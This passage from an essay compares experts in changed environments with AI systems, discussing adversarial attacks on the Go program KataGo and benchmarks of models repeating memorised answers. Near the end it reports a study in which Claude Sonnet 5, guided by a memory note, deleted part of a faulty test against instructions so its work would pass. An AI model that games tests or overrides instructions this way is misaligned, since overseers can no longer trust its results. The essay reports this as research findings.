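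In the interview, Kahneman guesses that a premortem will usually lead a team to adjust its plan but not to drop it. He also says that leaders resist most procedures that would expose their judgment to question, yet love the premortem. If his guess is right, they may love it partly because it seldom makes them drop a plan.

Cohen and colleagues use a similar exercise for judgments. An officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown his conclusion to be wrong, although all his observations are correct, and he has to explain how that could be. When he finds an explanation, he is told that it is not the right one and must find another. After about half an hour of practice, officers began to think of exceptions without being prompted.

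Of the scheduled methods, this exercise seems the most likely to help with a change that nobody has noticed, because it can begin with a judgment that the expert feels sure about. Suppose the crystal ball shows the estate agent that a house near the city centre will sell slowly. She might first blame the price, then the condition of the roof, and after a few more attempts wonder whether people still want to live near their offices. She still wouldn't know the answer, but she could ask buyers.

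### What a second look costs

Pausing can do harm when the situation keeps changing. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots a procedure for handling surprises. The pilots were to breathe and relax, call out the basic instrument readings, say what they thought the problem was, and then decide on a plan. Another 12 pilots practised the same emergencies without the procedure. All 24 then flew four new scenarios in a simulator. The table gives the average share of the researchers' criteria that the pilots met.

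| What the researchers assessed | Pilots taught the procedure | Other pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who had learned the procedure made better decisions but controlled the aircraft less well in the first moments. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail during take-off and the nose pitched up violently. Ten of the 12 pilots with the procedure let the nose rise too far. Landman and colleagues had usable recordings of eight of these ten. Five of the eight began calling out readings before they had brought the nose back down, although the researchers had told them to fly the plane first. The pilots still generally rated the procedure as useful, so their approval is poor evidence that it was harmless.

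Pausing also did not improve the pilots' understanding. In each of the four scenarios, equal numbers of pilots in the two groups met the criterion for identifying the problem. Nobody in either group realised that the cargo had moved.

The decisions improved anyway. Of the 11 pilots with the procedure whom the researchers could assess, 5 flew higher than planned after the cargo shift, compared with 1 of 11 in the other group. The five didn't know what was wrong, but the extra height gave them more room to recover. The fire captain did much the same when he ordered his men out of a house without knowing about the basement. An expert who suspects a change but can't identify it may do better to look for a cautious option than to keep trying to diagnose it.

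A second look can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the risk grows with skill. Suppose an expert's first judgment is right in 90 of 100 cases. On reflection, she corrects 3 of her 10 mistakes but changes one in 20 of her correct answers, or four or five cases, to wrong ones. She would have done slightly better to keep her first judgments. At her level of accuracy, reflection improves her results only if she corrects mistakes at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils correct answers.

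Suppose a change in her field then reduces her first judgments to 60 right in 100, and 30 of her 40 mistakes are due to the change. If she doesn't know about it, thinking harder probably won't correct those 30. She would then correct 3 of the 10 ordinary mistakes, spoil 3 correct answers and still have 60 right. If she could correct all kinds of mistakes at the same rate as before, she would correct 12 and spoil only 3.

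This is also why the evidence from chess players who improved on their first move may not apply to experts whose environment has changed. The players had everything they needed on the board or in the rules, so they could find a better move by thinking longer. An accountant who hasn't heard that a deduction has been abolished won't discover it by thinking longer about a tax return.

### Finding a change that breaks no expectation

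The accountant needs information from outside his head. One source is a record of outcomes, but in the earlier example, a single expert using the stricter rule had only a 58 percent chance of noticing from 20 cases that her accuracy had fallen from 80 to 60 percent. Five such experts pooling their results would have 100 cases in the same time. If they became suspicious when 70 or fewer of the 100 judgments were correct, they would detect the fall about 98 percent of the time and have a false alarm only about 1 percent of the time. This assumes that the change affects all five at once, as a new tax law or a shift in house buyers' tastes probably would.

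Even with perfect records, a manager who hires only graduates can't tell whether her rule still works unless she hires some people without degrees. Suppose 40 percent of them used to succeed, and better training has raised this to 70 percent. If she hires ten, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least seven will succeed, compared with about 5 percent under the old conditions. But if nothing has changed, she can expect about six of the ten to fail, and she will have to explain to her employer why she hired them. That risk may be why people seldom test a rule that appears to be working.

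Asking other people can be quicker. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman recommends that members of a group write down their conclusions before discussing them. The average guess of how many coins are in a jar becomes more accurate as more people guess, provided they don't hear each other's answers first.

However, colleagues can share a mistake without discussing it if they all learned their trade under the same conditions. Suppose each of ten estate agents is typically 10 days out when she predicts how long a house will take to sell. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the ten predictions will typically be only about 3 days out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because all ten agents still expect houses in the city centre to sell quickly, the average will be about 9 days out. The agents may find their agreement reassuring, but their average is only about a day more accurate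 than one agent's prediction.

Someone who learned elsewhere is less likely to share the expert's mistake. At the oil pumping station, for example, success came largely from outside consultants. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters know that people in other places understand the local conditions better, and that structural engineers know when to consult a chemical engineer. These professionals ask for help because they realise that a question lies outside their competence, but an expert who hasn't noticed a change in her field still believes she is competent to answer. She would need to consult outsiders regularly, even about cases that seem easy.

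Outsiders can be wrong too, like the nurse who moves from an adult ward to newborns. When she disagrees with the neonatal nurses, at least one side must be mistaken, so the disagreement is worth investigating, but the neonatal nurses should not simply defer to her. Similarly, the younger doctor's choice of drug gives the older doctor a reason to compare her patients with his, but it doesn't prove that her choice is better, since she may only be following what was fashionable when she trained.

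## Whether trained AI systems fail the same way

Kahneman and Klein would let an algorithm replace human judgment only if changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete, and even then they want people to watch for changes. Their other four conditions are confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and a benefit that justifies the cost.

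Suppose a bank fits a lending formula to ten years of loans, in which borrowers who had worked for one employer for many years nearly always repaid. Then the town's main factory announces that it will close. The formula still gives a high score to a man who has worked there for twenty years, as quickly as before. The loan officer can't tell from the score that long service at this factory is no longer a good sign.

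The loan officer may not notice either, because people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, an effect psychologists call automation bias. Even a careful supervisor can miss a change. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a week, including ten of a new kind that it always gets wrong. If the supervisor checks one case in 20 at random, she has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the ten in a given week. A single error among the 50 or so cases she checks would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

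Modern AI systems learn from far more examples than a lending formula does, and nobody can list the variables they use. The rule a system learns for choosing its actions is called its policy, and an input that differs in kind from the training data is called "out of distribution". Like an expert in a changed environment, a policy trained on one range of situations may act just as fluently outside it, with no signal that its training no longer applies. To support this comparison, researchers need to show that the system does worse on out-of-distribution inputs and that its output gives no warning. A system that did badly but signalled its uncertainty would be more like the fire chiefs at the oil pumping station, who knew they were lost.

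### Go programs and a strange opponent

By 2022, the best programs for the board game Go were far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest program then available to the public. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo. Human amateurs can beat this opponent, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

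KataGo estimates its chance of winning throughout a game. In the games it lost this way, the estimate was typically above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo had learned to make these estimates by playing against itself, and this trap was presumably rare in those games. An estimate of 99 percent may therefore have been quite accurate for the positions it had trained on. Like the estate agent, KataGo was making estimates in a setting that no longer matched the one it had learned in.

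Looking further ahead helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions before each move, although all the information needed to detect the danger was on the board.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching for one. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the trap, so KataGo's high losing rate doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary play. Nobody can test a human champion this way, because she would start learning from her losses. She may also have weaknesses that nobody has had the chance to find.

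KataGo's developers tried to repair the program by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then won almost no games, but after more training it won 47 percent of its games against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network. New opponents beat all three. The program trained for nine rounds lost 81 percent of its games to a new opponent trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power.

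Most of the reliable new attacks still used a ring, with small changes in its size or in the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle, and a player who understands the trap can explain the defence to a novice. The program had apparently learned to counter particular shapes without learning the general danger. These results cover networks up to May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

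### Medical questions with a misleading cue

The Go programs faced positions that their opponents had worked to create. With language models, researchers can make a smaller change by taking a familiar kind of question and adding a detail that makes the usual answer wrong.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind. In one, a patient who takes blood-thinning drugs becomes less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain. But the patient was born without a brain, so a brain scan makes no sense, and the right answer is to gather more information. Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 model recommended measuring the pressure on the forehead with a cuff that does not exist.

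Five physicians answered 66 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 52 percent for the best model. To measure confidence, the researchers gave each model every question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and checked how often its answers agreed. By this measure, the models were overconfident. But agreement between answers isn't the same as a statement of confidence, and the researchers report no similar measure for the physicians, so the study can't show that physicians are better than the models at knowing when they are wrong.

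Newer models soon caught up with physicians on this test. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to models that work through a problem in many steps before answering. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, got 75 percent right, and three others also did about as well as the physicians. The newer models were generally better calibrated too, meaning that the consistency of their answers was a better guide to their accuracy. However, Kim and colleagues had put their questions online, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

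Shidara and colleagues also suggest that the best models may be less prone than humans to the set effect. They base this on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, of which Claude Opus 4.1 consistently got 11 right and 5 wrong. This comparison is unfair to the physicians because the researchers selected questions on which the physicians had done badly. On the 20 questions that Claude got wrong most often, the physicians would probably do better than the model.

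A test of the set effect also needs an unaltered version of each question, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the question was hard. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key findings, so the correct diagnosis becomes a competing disease. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 percent.

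The table shows how models did on the second diagnosis when they had got the first one right. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | First diagnosis right | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then gave the new diagnosis | Then gave some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
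| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B with a checking procedure | 69% | 34% | 35% | 31% |

Missing medical knowledge does not fully explain these errors. Chen and colleagues included a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the altered description pointed to the new disease. These models could therefore often confirm the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, but gave the old one when they had to diagnose the case themselves. GPT-5 ignored the key findings completely in more than 35 percent of its errors. In other cases it mentioned them but analysed them too little, or returned to the usual diagnosis in its reasoning.

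This looks a lot like the heart-disease study, in which most participants gave the common diagnosis despite the missing click. But no doctors took Chen's test, so the table is no evidence that models keep an outdated diagnosis more often than doctors do. The test was also hard, because the researchers chose cases in which the two diseases had been almost equally likely. Even the best unaided model got only 54 percent of the first diagnoses right.

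Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the common patterns better. Their results don't support this well. The smallest of the three Qwen3 sizes they tested kept the old diagnosis in 54 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for each of the larger two.

The checking procedure in the last row resembles deliberate reflection in medicine. It makes the model list which findings are present, absent or unmentioned, look up evidence that separates the possible diseases, and work out what would be expected if each diagnosis were correct. The model also uses worked examples from earlier cases. The procedure greatly improved the first diagnoses, but among the cases where the first diagnosis was right, the share of correct second diagnoses rose only from 29 to 35 percent.

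### Riddles without the trick

Riddles make it easier to compare models with people because they require no medical training. One well-known riddle is about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine language models and 100 people. The table shows the share of correct answers.

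| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 91 percent of their errors on those riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't needed. To test memorization, the researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a familiar answer can keep a model from solving a changed problem.

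The human results are less useful for a comparison with experts, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no memorised answer to resist. A fairer comparison would test whether people who know the cowboy riddle by heart notice the word "Monday". Some of them would probably miss it and give the memorised answer about the horse.

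The models' behaviour can also be defended. If nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has a trick, it is reasonable to expect one, just as it was reasonable for the shopper to trust a badge that had always meant a good kettle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to judge what each question required. This is fair here, because the altered word was in the question, whereas the shopper could not see who had made her kettle.

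Other studies found similar failures. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven leading models solved classic logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than humans on altered versions, often confidently repeating the memorised solution. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a study in which slight changes to familiar answer patterns sometimes cut models' accuracy by more than half. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions with a hidden physical requirement, such as one about going to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk fails because the car has to be there. Models averaged 40 percent on these questions.

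Not all models fail this way. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91 percent of all the questions correctly and usually stopped looking for a trick when there wasn't one. None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode. Using one might have helped, since the models that caught up with physicians on Kim's questions did.

### New tasks and changed tasks

Language models have become much better at tasks they have never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation first tested this with puzzles on coloured grids, each with its own hidden rule. GPT-4o scored 5 percent on them in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 76 percent in December of that year. A later test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve, and the system has to work out what to do by acting and seeing what happens. Leading models scored below 1 percent when the foundation released the test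 in March 2026, but the best scores rose steeply over the next six months.

This makes it hard to argue that AI systems can only repeat what they learned in training. It also suggests that some of the riddle results may be out of date, because current models may do much better on the altered riddles than Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models whose accuracy fell most.

But a system that is good at new tasks may still fail to notice that a familiar one has changed. In an unfamiliar environment, no stored answer fits, so the system has to explore, and it gets feedback from each action. The altered cowboy riddle looks familiar, so even a system that is excellent at exploring could give the stored answer instead, and it would get no feedback showing that the answer is wrong.

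The same difference exists for people. The cook preparing her first goose knows she has something to learn, but the nurse who moves from adults to newborns sees signs she thinks she already understands. The nurse's ability to learn helps only once something has made her doubt that the signs mean what they did in adults.

To test whether AI systems notice a changed environment, researchers could let a system do a job well for some time, then change one rule without announcing it. They could count the system's wrong actions before it stops using the old rule and compare that count with experienced people's. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would be a reason to expect good results, but it can't replace such a test.

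### Which similarities researchers have measured

Researchers have measured one similarity fairly well. Both experienced people and language models sometimes give a familiar answer when a visible detail makes it wrong, even though they know enough to do better. In the smothered-mate experiment, every candidate master who missed the short mate found it once the familiar one was gone. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could often confirm a diagnosis that they failed to make.

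The causes may be alike, but the evidence doesn't show that the same process is at work in people and networks. For chess players, it comes from their eye movements, and for models, from how well they remembered the original riddles. In KataGo, Wang and colleagues found a few channels deep in the network that responded differently when a single stone broke the ring. These observations all fit the idea that a learned pattern can block a better response.

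The similarity in confidence is also uncertain, because the studies measured different things. KataGo's 99 percent was a learned prediction, while Kim and colleagues measured how consistently models answered. Researchers usually ask human experts how sure they are. All three measures can be high when the answer is wrong, but their values aren't comparable.

Consistency could even become an advantage for AI systems, because a hospital can test it. The hospital can ask a model the same question 15 times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and send the case to a doctor if the answers differ. It can't do that with a physician, who would remember the case. But the test doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently wrong on a quarter of the questions that most physicians missed.

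None of these studies reproduces the most dangerous kind of change, in which the cases look the same but the cues now predict something else. In the altered riddles and medical cases, the decisive detail was in the text, where a careful reader could have found it. At the skyscraper fire, the commander could not see that the heat shielding was damaged, and a model given the same view could not have seen it either. About half of Kim's questions include an option to seek more information, which begins to test whether a person or a model would ask about something they cannot see, such as the damaged shielding.

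### Learning after training

The biggest difference between experts and AI systems may be that experts can learn from a mistake as they work, while trained systems usually can't. A Go player who lost to the ring trick would probably be more careful the next time she saw a ring forming, but the fixed copy of KataGo kept losing to it. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually don't change while people use it either, so giving an outdated answer a thousand times in one day doesn't make it less likely to give the same answer the next day.

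A model can still use new information in its context, the text it can read while it works. If an accountant pastes a new tax law into the conversation, the model can apply it at once, without months of practice. But having the information isn't always enough. The models in the riddle study got about half of the riddles wrong even though the altered word was in their context. The expert accountants had a similar problem when they had just read that a deduction no longer applied.

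People also know something about how they learned their skills. The doctor with the old drug can remember roughly when she last studied the subject and ask what has changed since. A developer can tell a model today's date and when its training data ended, which may prompt it to look for newer information. But the model can't search its training data to check whether a belief came from thousands of recent cases or from one old textbook.

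Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to share mistakes even more than experts with similar training do. Estate agents who trained in the same market tend to make the same mistakes, but each has also had her own clients. Chen and colleagues tested two systems in which several copies of Qwen3-32B discussed each case. The systems kept the old diagnosis 40 and 42 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 43 percent for a single copy, and they got both diagnoses right less often than the single copy did. Even separately trained programs can share a weakness. The opponent trained against KataGo loses to amateurs, but it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program.

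Because copies of a model are identical, once someone finds a mistake, a developer can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas a profession has to persuade its members one by one. But retraining KataGo protected it mainly against the attacks it had already encountered.

Some developers let a model learn from its work by having it write notes to read during later tasks. These notes can help, but they can also give the model new habits. *The Memory Trap* (2026) includes a programming task in which a faulty test made an honest solution impossible, and the instructions told the model not to change the tests. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 left the test alone in all six runs. With a note from earlier tasks, it cheated in all six. In one of these runs, it cited the note, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted the faulty part of the test. This is only one task, but the difference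 is too large to attribute to chance, and the notes caused it without any change to the model's weights.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its failures. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a run of 200 tasks in which GPT-5.4 updated a list of strategies after seeing both its successes and its failures. The researchers expected it to remove bad strategies, but it turned patterns from its failed attempts into new ones, and two of the five strategies on the final list were versions of the same made-up rule. The feedback was accurate, since each failed attempt came with its wrong output, but the model still had to work out what had caused the failure. People find this hard too, which may be why, in the lens model studies, telling them the outcomes of their judgments did not clearly improve their accuracy.
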